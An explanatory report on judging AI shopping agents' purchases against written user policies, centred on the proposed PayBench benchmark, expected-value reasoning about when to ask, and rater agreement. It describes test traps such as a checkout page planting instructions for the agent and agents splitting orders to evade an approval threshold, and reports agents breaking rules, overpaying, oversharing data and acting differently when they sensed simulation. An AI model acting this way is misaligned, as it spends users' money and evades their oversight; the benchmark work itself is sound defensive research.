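# Judging an AI agent's purchases against a written user policy when the user's intent is unclear

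## What an agent with a payment card has to decide

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions for a user instead of only answering questions. Some agents can now spend money. The user asks for something in ordinary words, and the agent searches shops, picks an item and pays with a card or wallet the user has connected. Law and economics use the term "principal" for a person someone else acts for, and shopping agents raise some of the same problems as human buyers and brokers. Just before payment, the agent can buy, ask for approval or refuse. The user's words often don't settle which of these the user would want. An instruction is underspecified when several actions would satisfy it and the user would be unhappy with some of them.

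Researchers who test such agents need a correct response to compare the agent's behaviour with. They can write down the user's standing rules before the test, such as a spending limit and a list of allowed sellers, and derive the correct response from them. Anyone can then check the rules instead of guessing what the user wants. It is less clear how much of what users want these rules capture.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. For now, users must approve every purchase after seeing the items, the total and the card, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). OpenAI expects them eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time, and the agent will then have to decide for itself when to ask.

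Most consumers do not yet trust AI to pay for them. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task and 23% trust it with transactions. PYMNTS's *Consumers Use AI Assistants but Hesitate to Hand Over Their Wallets* gives the same 23% for US consumers, citing research by Visa, which has a commercial interest in the result. In Accenture's *Consumer Pulse Research 2026* (2026), 74% of 25,590 respondents in 16 countries would let an agent handle routine tasks, and 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping. Written rules may not be enough to reassure people. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that three-quarters of online adults in the US, UK and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent that pays autonomously, even if they could set limits and rules in advance. Manic (2026),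 in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, estimates that agents placed about one Black Friday order in 6,150, though the share is probably this small partly because few people have an agent that can pay.

### Instruction, policy and intent

A user who connects a card gives the agent the technical ability to pay. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) call this credential authority and distinguish it from the question they study, whether the agent should complete a particular purchase without checking. Wagman (2026) makes much the same distinction in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*: "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge."

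The agent bases that judgement on the user's instruction and the user's policy. The instruction is what the user asks for on one occasion, and the policy is a set of standing rules the user wrote before that occasion was known. With PayBox, for example, a wallet for Claude and ChatGPT agents that Fortune (2026) described in July, the user gives the order in plain English and separately limits the wallet to purchases under $100 or requires a notification before every purchase. Visa describes similar controls for its work with OpenAI, including spending limits and approval thresholds.

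Behind both texts is the user's intent, meaning what the user actually wants from the purchase. Nobody writes that down in full. People type instructions in a hurry, and some of what they want they discover only when they see the item. The texts can fall short of the intent in four ways that matter here:

- A missing fact. "Order a new filter for the fridge," from a user who never gave the fridge's model number.
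- A missing permission. "See what a decent office chair would cost," after which the agent finds one and has every detail it needs to order it.
- An unstated preference. "Buy a 55-inch TV for under $600," from a user who mostly plays video games and did not think to mention it.
- A rule whose wording and purpose diverge. A limit of "$100 per purchase", and a $180 pair of speakers that the shop also sells singly at $90 each.

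An agent usually notices when it is missing a fact, because it cannot, for example, choose between two filters without the model number. But it can have every fact and still lack permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios about when agents should check with the user, therefore counts requests for information and requests for approval as separate responses. Asking which of two files the user means is a request for information, while asking whether it may delete a file permanently is a request for approval. Lack of permission does not by itself determine whether the agent should act, since people approve of some actions they never asked for.

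Unstated preferences are harder to catch. An agent can buy a television that is in stock, within budget and the right size, and the transaction will show no sign that a preference was missed. Wahba describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 personal agents to shop for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance. Many misunderstood what the shopper wanted or did not know which questions to ask, such as whether the TV was suitable for games. Better knowledge of the user's tastes would help, but an agent can be sure that a chair suits the user and still have no authority to order it.

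The problem with the speakers lies in the policy itself, so adding more rules would not obviously fix it. The user probably set the $100 limit to review any large purchase before it happens. Placing two $90 orders follows the wording of the limit but defeats its purpose. A policy can also block purchases the user would want. A user who listed allowed sellers to avoid counterfeits may have left out the manufacturer's own shop, and an agent that follows the list will reject the safest seller.

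### What could make a purchase correct

Suppose a user asks for "a desk lamp, about $40", and the best match the agent can find costs $46. The only relevant rule in the user's policy requires the agent to ask before spending more than $50. The agent has to decide whether to buy the lamp.

The text of the policy allows the agent to buy the lamp because the price is below the threshold. This standard is attractive because any two people who check will reach the same result. But the user was not thinking of lamps when writing the rule, and the rule sets no limit on how far a price may differ from the figure in an instruction.

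One could instead judge the purchase by what a sensible person in the agent's position would take "about $40" to cover. Courts apply a similar standard to human agents with ambiguous orders. The lamp is 15% over the stated figure, and sensible people could disagree about whether the instruction covers it.

A tester who wants a more definite standard could put the case to a few hundred users and treat the most common answer as correct. But if 60% would want the agent to ask and 40% would find the question a nuisance, "ask" is still the wrong answer for the 40%.

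The remaining standard, what this particular user would want, is the one users care about and the hardest to apply. A real person may not know what they want until they see the lamp on the screen. An invented person in a test scenario has no wishes beyond what the scenario's writer specified, so past a certain point there is no fact about what they want for the agent to get right or wrong.

The choice of standard makes no difference in easy cases. All four standards support buying at $39, and none does at $300. Readers therefore can't infer which standard a test's author had in mind if the test has only easy cases, but the results of a test with hard cases depend heavily on that standard.

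### When a question is worth the interruption

Even a tester who settles on the wishes of this particular user has to allow for the fact that the agent does not know them. It can only estimate. Let p be the chance that the user wants the purchase, g the gain to the user if so, L the loss if not, and c the cost of interrupting the user with a question. Then

- buying is worth pg − (1 − p)L,
- asking is worth pg − c,
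- refusing is worth 0.

Asking avoids the loss L because a user who does not want the item will decline it, but it always imposes the burden of an interruption, c. Buying and asking both secure the gain g when the user wants the item, so g does not affect the choice between them. The agent should buy without asking when the expected loss from an unwanted purchase, (1 − p)L, is less than c. Asking is better than refusing when the expected gain, pg, is greater than c.

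For the lamp at $46, take p = 0.8, g = $20 and c = $1. If the lamp is on final sale, an unwanted lamp leaves the user $15 worse off. If the user can return it for $4, the loss is $4.

| Response | Final sale (L = $15) | Returnable (L = $4) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0.8 × $20 − 0.2 × $15 = $13.00 | 0.8 × $20 − 0.2 × $4 = $15.20 |
| Ask | 0.8 × $20 − $1 = $15.00 | 0.8 × $20 − $1 = $15.00 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

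The agent should ask about the lamp on final sale and buy the returnable one, although the user, the instruction and the price are the same. The decision to buy is fragile because its margin is only 20 cents, which disappears if the question costs 50 cents instead of a dollar, or if p is 0.7 instead of 0.8. No test author can measure these quantities that finely, so anyone who marks "buy" as the expected action for a scenario like this is implicitly assuming their values.

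*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this kind of reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that examined the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or prepared the calendar entry without asking. Horvitz gave a value to every combination of what the program does and what the user wants. The expected value of each response, plotted against the probability, is then a straight line, and the best response at any probability is the one with the highest line. The best response changes at two thresholds where lines cross, one between doing nothing and asking, and the other between asking and acting.

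In the notation used for the lamp, the agent should refuse when p is below c/g, buy when p is above 1 − c/L, and ask in between. The lower threshold is 0.05 for both lamps, and the upper one is about 0.93 on final sale and 0.75 with returns. Since the agent estimates p at 0.8, it should ask about the final-sale lamp and buy the returnable one. If a question about the returnable lamp costs more than about $3.33, asking is not the best choice at any value of p, and the agent should either buy the lamp or refuse.

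Horvitz also let LookOut's users set the two thresholds directly, and remarked that anyone who does so implicitly assumes some model of expected value. Similarly, a written spending rule such as "Ask before spending more than $50" is a rough substitute for the user's view of how bad a mistake would be. It is cruder than the calculation because it depends only on price. Under that rule the agent buys the lamp in both cases. If the sale is final, the user is $2 worse off on average than if the agent had asked, even though the agent followed the rule.

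This assumes that the user says yes if and only if they want the lamp. People who see many approval requests may stop reading them. If this user approved every unwanted lamp, asking would be worth $12 on final sale, a dollar less than buying without asking. The two options are worth the same when the user wrongly approves two out of three unwanted lamps. An agent that asks too often might cause this inattention itself, in which case c is not really a fixed number, because each question makes the next one a little less useful.

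The calculation also doesn't account for permission separately. A user who wanted the lamp may still object that the agent spent $46 without asking. The calculation can include that annoyance, but then most of the interesting disagreement is about what to include.

### Two kinds of error, and how far raters agree

An agent can make two kinds of error: overreach, which is acting when the reference answer was to ask or refuse, and overcaution, which is asking or refusing when the reference answer was to act. Pochampally calls nearly the same errors under-intervention and over-intervention, respectively.

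A test has to report both overreach and overcaution, because an agent can bring either one to zero by ignoring the case in front of it. An agent that always buys is never overcautious, and one that always asks never overreaches. Always asking also saves the user very little work; Shimizu and colleagues point out that constant confirmation turns every transaction back into human oversight. Overall accuracy does not expose the problem. On the DelegationBench scenarios that have a majority label from the human raters, an agent that always acted would match that label 46.3% of the time and one that always asked would match it 47.7% of the time, even though they make opposite errors.

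The overcaution rate counts a needless question and a needless refusal equally, although for a user who wants the lamp the question costs $1 and the refusal costs $20. Neither rate counts cases where the agent asks when it should have refused. Publishing the counts for every pair of expected and actual responses is more informative, because readers can calculate both rates from them and apply their own weights.

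Both rates also presuppose a reference answer, and where that answer comes from human raters it matters how far they agree. Simple percentages flatter the raters when one answer is much more common than the others. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

For labels such as "buy" and "ask", Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of label pairs that differ within the same scenario. Dₑ is the share that would differ if someone paired all the labels at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would predict.

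Suppose two raters label ten purchases "buy" or "ask" and disagree on two of them, so Dₒ is 0.2. If half of their twenty labels are "buy", two labels drawn at random would differ about 53% of the time, and alpha is 0.62. If only two of the twenty labels are "buy", two labels drawn at random would differ 19% of the time, and alpha is −0.06. The raters agree on eight of the ten purchases in both cases, but in the second case this is no evidence that they can pick out the same purchases as safe to make.

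For DelegationBench, Pochampally had three computer-science students independently label 156 scenarios. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was .543 on whether the agent should act at all and .437 on which of four responses it should give (act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse). Those values are roughly halfway between chance and unanimity. They could result from careless raters, vague scenarios, or real disagreement about what the agent should do, and alpha alone is not enough to tell which. Careless labelling calls for better raters, but if people really disagree, a single answer key will count as errors some purchases that some users would have wanted. Giving the raters a clear written policy should raise alpha, because they could read the answer off the rule, even if the rule didn't match what anybody wanted.

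## PayBench, a benchmark that fixes the right answer in advance

The three students who labelled scenarios for Pochampally disagreed about many of them. A test's author can avoid relying on such labels by writing the user's rules into each scenario and working out the correct response before testing any agent. Conor Plunkett planned such a benchmark, PayBench, in *Benchmarking for AI safety when spending human money* (2026), a funding proposal on the donation site Manifund. This account is based on that proposal, which describes the design but gives no results.

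Plunkett asked for $35,000, or at least $3,000 for a smaller version. Ryan Kidd, chief executive of the AI safety organisation MATS Research, gave $2,000 in mid-2026. Plunkett sold an AI agent company to the payments firm Crossmint in 2024 and now works there on payments and infrastructure for shopping agents. Crossmint advertises its products as tools clients use to build "agentic commerce" applications, so it could gain from a finding that agents need outside controls on their spending. Plunkett saw a risk in tying the benchmark to one company's infrastructure, so he planned to use a generic mock payment environment.

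His main hypothesis is that agents will often complete the visible task while breaking a constraint behind it. Other tests have found failures of this general type:

- ShellBench, a test of simulated workplace tasks released in November 2026, recorded safety failures in 2,589 of 26,151 otherwise correct runs, or about one in ten, according to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules*.
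- Singapore AISI (2026), the country's AI safety institute, tested three agents with its Korean counterpart. Agents that completed their tasks had often opened information they did not need or sent it to the wrong people.
- In the *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), some sellers requested a second payment for data the agent had already bought. Agents paid again in 52 of 108 such encounters.

These results make the hypothesis plausible. But the failure rate is 10% in one test and 48% in another, so it probably depends heavily on the trap, and PayBench's own rates are hard to predict from these results.

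### What a scenario contains

Each PayBench scenario has three parts. The first is the situation, which consists of the user's request, the rule in force and everything the agent will see, including prices, shipping, tax, the checkout page and any text a dishonest seller has planted there. The second is the right answer, which is to buy, ask for approval or refuse. If the right answer is to buy, the scenario also lists the acceptable products. The third labels the stakes as high if a mistake would be irreversible, be expensive or involve sensitive privacy or approval issues, and as low if it would waste a small amount that the user can recover.

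In the first phase the agent pays with a simulated card that has a fake balance. Plunkett planned 50 scenarios, ten in each of five categories:

- Spend limits. The agent must keep the full cost under the cap, counting tax, shipping, fees, currency conversion and recurring charges.
- Authorization scope. It may use only the sellers, product categories and payment methods the user allows.
- Consent and escalation. It must get a human above a price threshold, before a subscription or an irreversible action, and when an ambiguous choice is high-stakes.
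- Privacy and disclosure. It should reveal only the data the task requires.
- Adversarial robustness. It has to resist deceptive pages, manipulative sellers and prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in a page for the agent to read and obey.

The 50 scenarios form 25 pairs. Each pair has a trap, where the agent should not go ahead, and a "lookalike", where one changed detail makes it safe to act. For a charger "under $50", shipping might bring the total to $53.98 in the trap and $48.98 in the lookalike. An agent that refuses everything passes all 25 traps and fails all 25 lookalikes, and an agent that buys everything does the reverse.

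AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark, had already paired each harmful task, in areas such as fraud and harassment, with a benign counterpart, according to Princeton HAL's *AgentHarm Benchmark*. Its harmful tasks are harmful as requested, whereas PayBench's users ask for ordinary things like coffee or a charger, and the danger lies in the price, the seller or the user's own rules. The agent therefore has to read the checkout page and the policy closely to detect it.

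Pairs can also show whether an agent noticed the detail that changed, but only if Plunkett reports the results pair by pair. Suppose an agent gets 10 of the 25 traps and 10 of the 25 lookalikes wrong. It has 15 pairs fully right if the errors fall in the same pairs, but only five if they fall in different pairs. In the other 20, it either bought both times or held back both times, despite the changed detail. The planned metrics do not include a score per pair, though it would take very little work to compute.

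The changed detail can also give the answer away. In a pair about hotels, the word "non-refundable" might appear only in the trap. A program that searched for that word would then get both scenarios right without any judgement. The charger pair is less vulnerable to this because the agent has to add up the price.

### Models, controls and repeated runs

Plunkett planned to test three models in the first phase, one from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one with openly available weights. Each would run every scenario under three conditions: with no policy, with the policy in its prompt, and with a payment tool that enforces hard limits and blocks forbidden charges. The baseline is a simple program that always buys the cheapest item and never asks questions.

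Models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can buy in one run and ask in the next. Plunkett therefore planned to run each scenario five times for each model and condition, for a total of 50 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 2,250 runs, and to calculate a confidence interval for every rate. For one model under one condition, the 25 traps give 125 runs. If the agent wrongly buys in 20% of them and the runs are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. But runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. If all five always had the same result, the test would have only 25 independent observations and the margin would be about 16 points. The real margin is somewhere between the two, and comparisons between categories, with five traps each, would be very rough.

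When an agent isn't given the policy, its error rate measures how often it happens to break the user's rules. An agent that doesn't know about a $100 approval threshold cannot be evading it when it places two $65 orders, but the purchase still counts as unsafe under the fixed answer key. The error rate is therefore a useful baseline but weak evidence of the agent's judgement.

Hard limits in the payment tool should work well for anything a program can check, such as a total or a seller's name. But they would let through two $65 orders unless someone had programmed the tool to add up related orders. In a May 2026 draft of the proposal, also on Manifund, Plunkett acknowledged that the results might be obvious, with prompts performing poorly and tool-level controls performing better. He argued that the test would still be useful because it would identify the failures that remain after hard spending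 controls. Those failures will probably involve cases that depend on interpretation, which are also the hardest to put in an answer key.

In the May draft, Plunkett counted attempted payments as well as completed ones. In the later version, Plunkett counts cases in which the agent "proceeds", which could mean attempting a payment or completing one. This ambiguity complicates comparisons between the controls. If an attempt that the tool blocks still counts as unsafe, hard limits can lower the rate only by changing what the agent tries to do; otherwise, they lower it automatically.

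The second phase would have 250 scenarios and six conditions. The new ones would be a policy in structured form, a checking tool that the agent must call before paying, and a human approval gate. Plunkett also planned to have five to ten people do a sample of the tasks, and to rerun 25 of the first scenarios in a more realistic sandbox. Another check would present tasks openly as an evaluation in some runs and as real use in others. That seems worthwhile, since Singapore AISI observed agents acting as if they knew their environment was simulated.

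### How the policy produces an answer

The benchmark's rules imply a procedure for deriving the expected action, though Plunkett does not set one out. The author works out the full cost of each product and removes those that break a limit or come from a forbidden seller or category. If an acceptable product remains, the agent should ask when a rule requires approval and buy the product otherwise. If no acceptable product remains, the agent should not buy.

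The proposal has ten example scenarios, and this procedure settles some of them much more firmly than others:

| Example | What settles it | What is left to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Charger "under $50" costs $53.98 with shipping | Arithmetic | Whether to ask or refuse |
| $130 order split into two $65 orders | Rule: approval above $100 | When two orders are one purchase |
| $1 trial becomes a $39 monthly subscription | Rule: approval before a subscription | Very little |
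| Non-refundable hotel is cheaper | Rule: refundable bookings only | Very little |
| Freelancer marks own invoice "approved" | Rule: approval comes from the user | Very little |
| Checkout page tells the agent to add a warranty | Rule: ignore planted instructions | Very little |
| Product is outside the permitted category or has unclear ingredients | Rule, in part | What counts as unclear |
| Coffee from "the usual supplier" is cheaper at an unapproved shop | Rule, in part | Which supplier is the usual one |
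| A website charges for a document that is free from the official source | Interpretation | Whether convenience is worth the fee |
| User "clearly authorizes" a $200 router | Interpretation | What counts as clear |

Arithmetic alone doesn't settle even the charger case, because many shoppers who say "under $50" are thinking of the price on the product page. Plunkett stipulates that limits include shipping and tax, so a total of $53.98 is $3.98 too much and the agent can't buy this charger. That still doesn't determine whether the agent should ask the user about the extra $3.98 or simply report that nothing fits, and a user who badly needs a charger would much prefer to be asked.

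The split order has the same structure as the $180 pair of speakers. Each $65 payment is under the $100 threshold, so a literal reading allows both. Plunkett calls the example "approval threshold evasion", which implies that the user wanted to approve the $130 order as a whole. That is surely right when an agent splits one order to avoid asking for approval. It is less obvious when a user asks for a $65 keyboard in the morning and a $65 monitor arm after lunch, so a scenario's author would need a rule for when to count separate orders as one.

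For the coffee, the list of allowed sellers rules out the cheap shop, but the agent still has to work out who "the usual supplier" is. If the office has bought all its coffee from one approved seller, the phrase clearly means that seller. If it bought from one seller for two years and from another for the last two months, reasonable people could name either, and the written policy doesn't help unless it specifically addresses coffee.

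### Sending unclear, expensive choices to the user

For some of these cases, Plunkett has a fallback rule that the agent must ask a human when a choice is ambiguous and the stakes are high. If the order is for $4,000 of coffee that the seller won't take back, whoever writes the answer key only needs to establish that the request has two plausible readings and that a mistake would be expensive. "Ask" is then the correct answer whichever supplier the office manager meant.

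This is clever because people who disagree about what a user wants may still agree that the request is unclear. It also fits the expected-value calculation for the lamp. If a question costs $1 and the wrong hotel room would waste $300, the agent should book without asking only if it is more than 99.7% sure that the user wants the room, so almost any real doubt justifies asking.

The fallback rule is cruder than the calculation because it doesn't weigh the downsides of asking. Suppose an office is offline, the user's request could mean either of two expensive routers, and the user is on a flight for the next six hours. Waiting for an answer might do more harm than buying the wrong router, but the rule still requires the agent to ask.

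The author must also judge whether the request is ambiguous and whether the stakes are high before the rule applies. Almost any request has some second reading, and people draw the line in different places when researchers ask them to. Stakes are also hard to classify. Plunkett gives no dollar figure for "expensive", and neither a $6 item that can't be returned nor a $400 item with free returns is clearly high or low stakes. The definition of high stakes also includes "approval-sensitive" mistakes, which is nearly circular because the label is supposed to help decide whether the agent needed approval.

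The fallback rule gives no answer when the stakes are low, so the answer key needs some other basis for those cases. For example, an agent unsure which of two suppliers to use for a $15 bag of coffee might reasonably pick one, and asking the user might count against it as unnecessary.

### From hidden preferences to a survey

Each scenario in the May draft on Manifund had an instruction, a payment policy, a mock shop, the expected safe behaviour and a "hidden preference", something the user wanted but had not stated. For a television, the hidden preference might have been that the user plays video games. The author had invented the user and the preference, so nobody could dispute the answer.

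The agent may have no way to find out what the user intended. If the scenario contains clues, such as a games console in the order history, the test measures whether the agent uses them. Without clues, the agent can only guess, and a careful human buyer could make the same mistake.

In the later version, Plunkett removed this field and added a survey for scenarios that depend on unstated preferences. Respondents see the instruction and the options and say what they would have wanted the agent to do. Plunkett keeps a scenario only if at least seven of ten respondents agree on the expected behaviour, and otherwise rewords or drops it. Respondents also label each product acceptable or unacceptable, so an automatic scorer can check whether a purchase was reasonable. The budget includes $2,000 for the survey, external review and validation, and the amount for the mock environment is $2,000 lower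 than before.

The standard of correctness changed with the method, from what one fictional user wants to the most common answer among several real people. The new standard is easier to defend, but even an agent that knew what every user wanted would not get a perfect score.

Plunkett says that respondents see the instruction and the options, but does not mention whether they see the policy. Their answers are evidence of what people want, independent of the policy, only if they don't see it. Otherwise, some will probably base their answers on it, and their agreement will partly measure how clearly Plunkett wrote it. Plunkett also does not specify who the first ten respondents are. Ten colleagues from the payments industry might agree with each other more than ten ordinary shoppers would.

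### How reliable seven out of ten is

Ten people are a small sample, so a scenario can pass or fail the survey by luck. Suppose a share p of all users would give the expected answer, and Plunkett picks ten users at random. The chance that exactly k of the ten give it is

C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from ten. The scenario passes if k is 7, 8, 9 or 10. For p = 0.6, the four chances are 0.215, 0.121, 0.040 and 0.006, which add up to 0.38. So a scenario on which four users in ten disagree with the key still has a 38% chance of getting in.

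In the second phase, Plunkett planned to expand the survey to about 50 people chosen to reflect different demographic groups. The last column of the table assumes that the threshold stays at 70%, or 35 of 50 people.

| Share of all users who give the expected answer | Chance of at least 7 out of 10 | Chance of at least 35 out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 38% | 10% |
| 70% | 65% | 57% |
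| 80% | 88% | 97% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The small survey usually keeps scenarios that people agree on, but it often fails to reject those they don't. If half of Plunkett's candidate scenarios have 60% agreement and half have 80%, about 30% of those that pass will come from the 60% group. When exactly seven out of ten people agree, the 95% confidence interval for true agreement is 35% to 93%.

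Rewording can make this worse. When a scenario fails, Plunkett may reword it to make it clearer and, presumably, survey it again. If the new wording is clearer, agreement really does rise. But if it changes nothing of substance and agreement stays at 60%, the scenario has a 62% chance of passing at least once in two attempts and a 76% chance in three. Plunkett could guard against this by limiting the number of attempts or by testing the final wording on a fresh group of people.

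The survey could also confirm the wrong answer. If the key is whichever response gets at least seven votes, a response that only 40% of users favour will qualify about 5% of the time. The risk is smaller if Plunkett writes down the expected action first and uses the survey only to check it. The proposal does not specify which method it uses, but it describes the key as "validated" by the survey, which suggests the safer one.

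If both scenarios in a pair need the survey and each has 80% agreement, both will pass about 77% of the time, assuming the two results are independent. If either fails, Plunkett would have to discard or repair the whole pair, because without its lookalike, a trap can't be used to tell a careful agent from one that refuses everything.

With 50 respondents, chance errors become small except near the threshold. If 25% of users want something else, a larger survey will measure that disagreement more precisely but will not reduce it.

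### Does the filter throw out the hard cases?

PayBench is supposed to show how agents behave when the user's intent is unclear, but Plunkett drops the scenarios on which survey respondents can't agree. An agent could do well on the remaining scenarios and still handle unclear requests badly.

The reply is that an answer key should contain only answers people agree on. If half of users would want the agent to buy and half would want it to ask, marking either response wrong doesn't measure the agent's judgement. It adds noise to the score and might push developers to train agents toward the preferences of whoever wrote the key.

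The reply is right about scoring. The objection is also weaker than it looks, because the filter removes only scenarios where people disagree about the right response, and people can agree on how to handle an unclear request. The $4,000 coffee order has two plausible suppliers, but most people would probably want the agent to ask, so the scenario would pass the filter.

This kind matters, though, because it is concentrated where agents have to switch from buying to asking. Take the lamp for "about $40" again. Suppose 10% of users would want a question at $42, 45% at $46 and 85% at $52. The survey will very probably keep the scenarios at $42 and $52 and drop the one at $46. An agent that starts asking at $43 and one that starts at $51 then get identical scores, although their users would have quite different experiences. PayBench can detect a threshold that is far from where most people would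 put it, but it provides little information about agents whose thresholds are roughly right.

For the same reason, its error rates will not apply to everyday shopping. They describe cases on which most people agree, and real requests are not filtered this way. Plunkett wants the second phase to have much more variety in "instruction ambiguity", but that will be hard to achieve if the survey keeps removing ambiguous scenarios.

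Plunkett could make better use of the disputed scenarios by keeping them out of the score and publishing them separately, with the survey counts next to the agents' responses. If six of ten people want a question and an agent buys every time, readers can see that it asks less often than most users want, without each purchase being called an error. τ-bench, which tests whether customer-service agents follow a company's policy, offers a partial precedent. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* computes its scores on a curated subset of tasks, for a more reliable estimate, and links to the original set of 50 for comparison. At a minimum, Plunkett could report how many scenarios the survey removed. The objection hardly matters if it removed three of 50, but if it removed 30, the benchmark mostly tests clear cases.

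### Three answers and two rates

In the May draft on Manifund, the primary metric was the share of scenarios in which the agent made or attempted a payment that violated the user's intent or rules. An agent that never paid for anything would have scored perfectly on this metric, though Plunkett also planned to measure false refusals as a secondary metric.

The later version has two main measures, which Plunkett would always report together. The unsafe action rate measures how often the agent goes ahead when it should have stopped, asked or refused. The false refusal rate measures how often it stops, asks or refuses when it was free to act. These correspond to overreach and overcaution. Plunkett would use them to compare controls. Suppose one control cuts unsafe actions from 30% to 10% but raises false refusals from 5% to 45%, while another cuts unsafe actions to 12% and raises false refusals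 to 8%. The first control looks slightly better on unsafe actions alone, but few users would choose it after seeing its false refusal rate.

The answer key has three values, however, and the two rates reduce them to a choice between acting and not acting:

| Expected action | Agent buys | Agent asks | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Correct, if the product is acceptable | False refusal | False refusal |
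| Ask | Unsafe action | Correct | Counts in neither rate |
| Refuse | Unsafe action | Counts in neither rate | Correct |

The loss of detail matters most for the fallback rule, which exists to send unclear, expensive choices to the user. An agent that silently refused every such request would score as well on both headline rates as one that asked the user each time. Plunkett's secondary metrics include "clarification quality", which might reveal the difference, but Plunkett does not define it.

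PayBench's answer key also has only one option for consulting the user, "ask for approval", whereas Pochampally counts requests for a missing fact separately. An agent would apparently pass if it asked "Shall I go ahead with the coffee?" without mentioning that there are two possible suppliers, and the user might approve the wrong one.

The two definitions also don't cover an agent that is right to buy but buys the wrong product. If the key lists two acceptable chargers and the agent orders a third that doesn't fit the user's phone, it has neither gone ahead when it should have stopped nor refused. The May draft's broader metric would have counted this as a violation of the user's intent. The later version lists the acceptable products for each scenario, so it could count this error too, but Plunkett would need to add a third rate or widen the definition of an unsafe action.

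Plunkett splits the unsafe action rate by stakes, so that a few dollars wasted on shipping are not averaged with an irreversible loss. The list of metrics does not split false refusals this way. A needless question about a phone case takes the user a few seconds to answer, while in Plunkett's router example the agent's hesitation leaves an office without internet. Both would add the same amount to the false refusal rate.

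## A study in which people drew the line in different places

Plunkett's survey leaves out scenarios that people disagree on. Shimizu and colleagues, who work at the research arm of the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZO, kept such scenarios and studied the disagreement. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, published in October 2026, they gave 15 people and 16 language models the same scenarios and had them decide how far a shopping agent could go without asking.

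### Fit and permission

The study separates fit from permission. Fit, written φ(p, u), is how well product p suits user u, on a scale from 0 to 1. Permission, written π(p, e, u), is the furthest step the agent may take without asking. It also depends on e, the evidence about the product and the terms of sale. A shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow shoes may love a sneaker with a wide toe but still want the agent to ask before buying it if the sale is final or if no reviewer mentions comfort.

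Shimizu and colleagues varied four conditions that could affect permission:

- Product evidence. The product information either settles the shopper's main concern, such as whether a hoodie runs small, or it is missing or contradictory.
- Returnability. The shop accepts returns within 30 days for about $8 in shipping, or the sale is final.
- Price. The item costs between 12% and 90% of the user's limit for that category.
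- Urgency. The item is in stock, or stock is low and likely to sell out.

They also varied fit, to see whether a poor match with the user's taste would prevent a purchase. These conditions don't cover everything that matters, since some models stopped buying when Shimizu and colleagues later changed only the seller, to one with no ratings. At least one of the conditions, whether an action can be undone, also matters outside shopping. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether they could undo what an agent had done.

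### Fifteen shoppers and 270 cases

People judged cases involving ten clothing shoppers and five hotel guests. Each shopper is based on a real Amazon customer who raised the same concern, such as fit, in reviews of at least two purchases. The hotel guests' concerns, such as noisy rooms, come from Booking.com reviews. A language model turned each concern into a short history, a neutral request and a product to consider.

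The study has 270 cases, made up of 18 versions for each of 15 shoppers. In each shopper's base version, everything favours buying: the product matches the shopper's taste, the product information resolves the concern, returns are possible, the price is 60% of the limit and there is no rush. The other 17 versions make something worse or at least different. Eight change a single detail, such as making the sale final, and nine combine changes, such as an unexplained bargain from a seller with no ratings.

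The annotators took the role of the shopper and chose the most the agent could do on its own in each case: don't buy, confirm first or buy automatically. The guidelines included equal warnings against buying too readily and too rarely. One annotator labelled all 270 cases and the other 14 labelled 60 each, for a total of 1,110 labels, or four to five per case.

The panel is small and has close ties to the study. One annotator, who is an author, labelled everything and supplied 24% of the labels. Another annotator became an author later. Both finished labelling before they saw any results. The other annotators came from the authors' professional and academic network.

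### What people chose when nothing was wrong

Of the 63 labels given to the 15 base cases, 4 were for not buying, 33 for confirming first and 26 for buying automatically. The price in these cases was well under the user's written ceiling for automatic purchases, and nothing else gave cause for concern. An answer key based on that ceiling would therefore list "buy" as the correct action, which contradicts more than half of the labels.

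| Answer in the key | Labels it matches | Without the two authors' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 26 of 63 (41%) | 20 of 45 (44%) |
| Ask | 33 of 63 (52%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| Don't buy | 4 of 63 (6%) | 4 of 45 (9%) |

No single answer matches more than 52% of the labels, well short of the 70% agreement that Plunkett requires in the proposal on Manifund. "Ask" leads by only one label when the two authors' labels are excluded, so I read this as a nearly even split rather than a preference for asking.

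The set-up may also have favoured "ask". An annotator who chooses "confirm first" never has to answer the question a real agent would send, so the interruption cost c in the lamp calculation is zero for them. But they also lose no money if the hoodie is a bad buy, which should make them more willing to allow automatic purchases. It's hard to know which effect is bigger, though users who write their own permission rules also tend to choose "ask".

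The 63 labels cover 15 different cases, and a key could give a different answer for each. In 4 of the 15, all the annotators who saw the case agreed. Judging by the published agreement figures, a key with the most popular answer for each base case would match roughly 70% of the labels. That probably overstates how well the key would match users in general, because each case has only about four labels. Even if users were evenly divided between "ask" and "buy", the more popular answer would get an average of 69% in samples of four. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) deals with the same problem in emotion labelling, where disagreement limits the accuracy any model can reach and a handful of labels per item gives a biased estimate of that limit. Some base cases might pass a 70% filter, but the study has too few labels per case to identify them.

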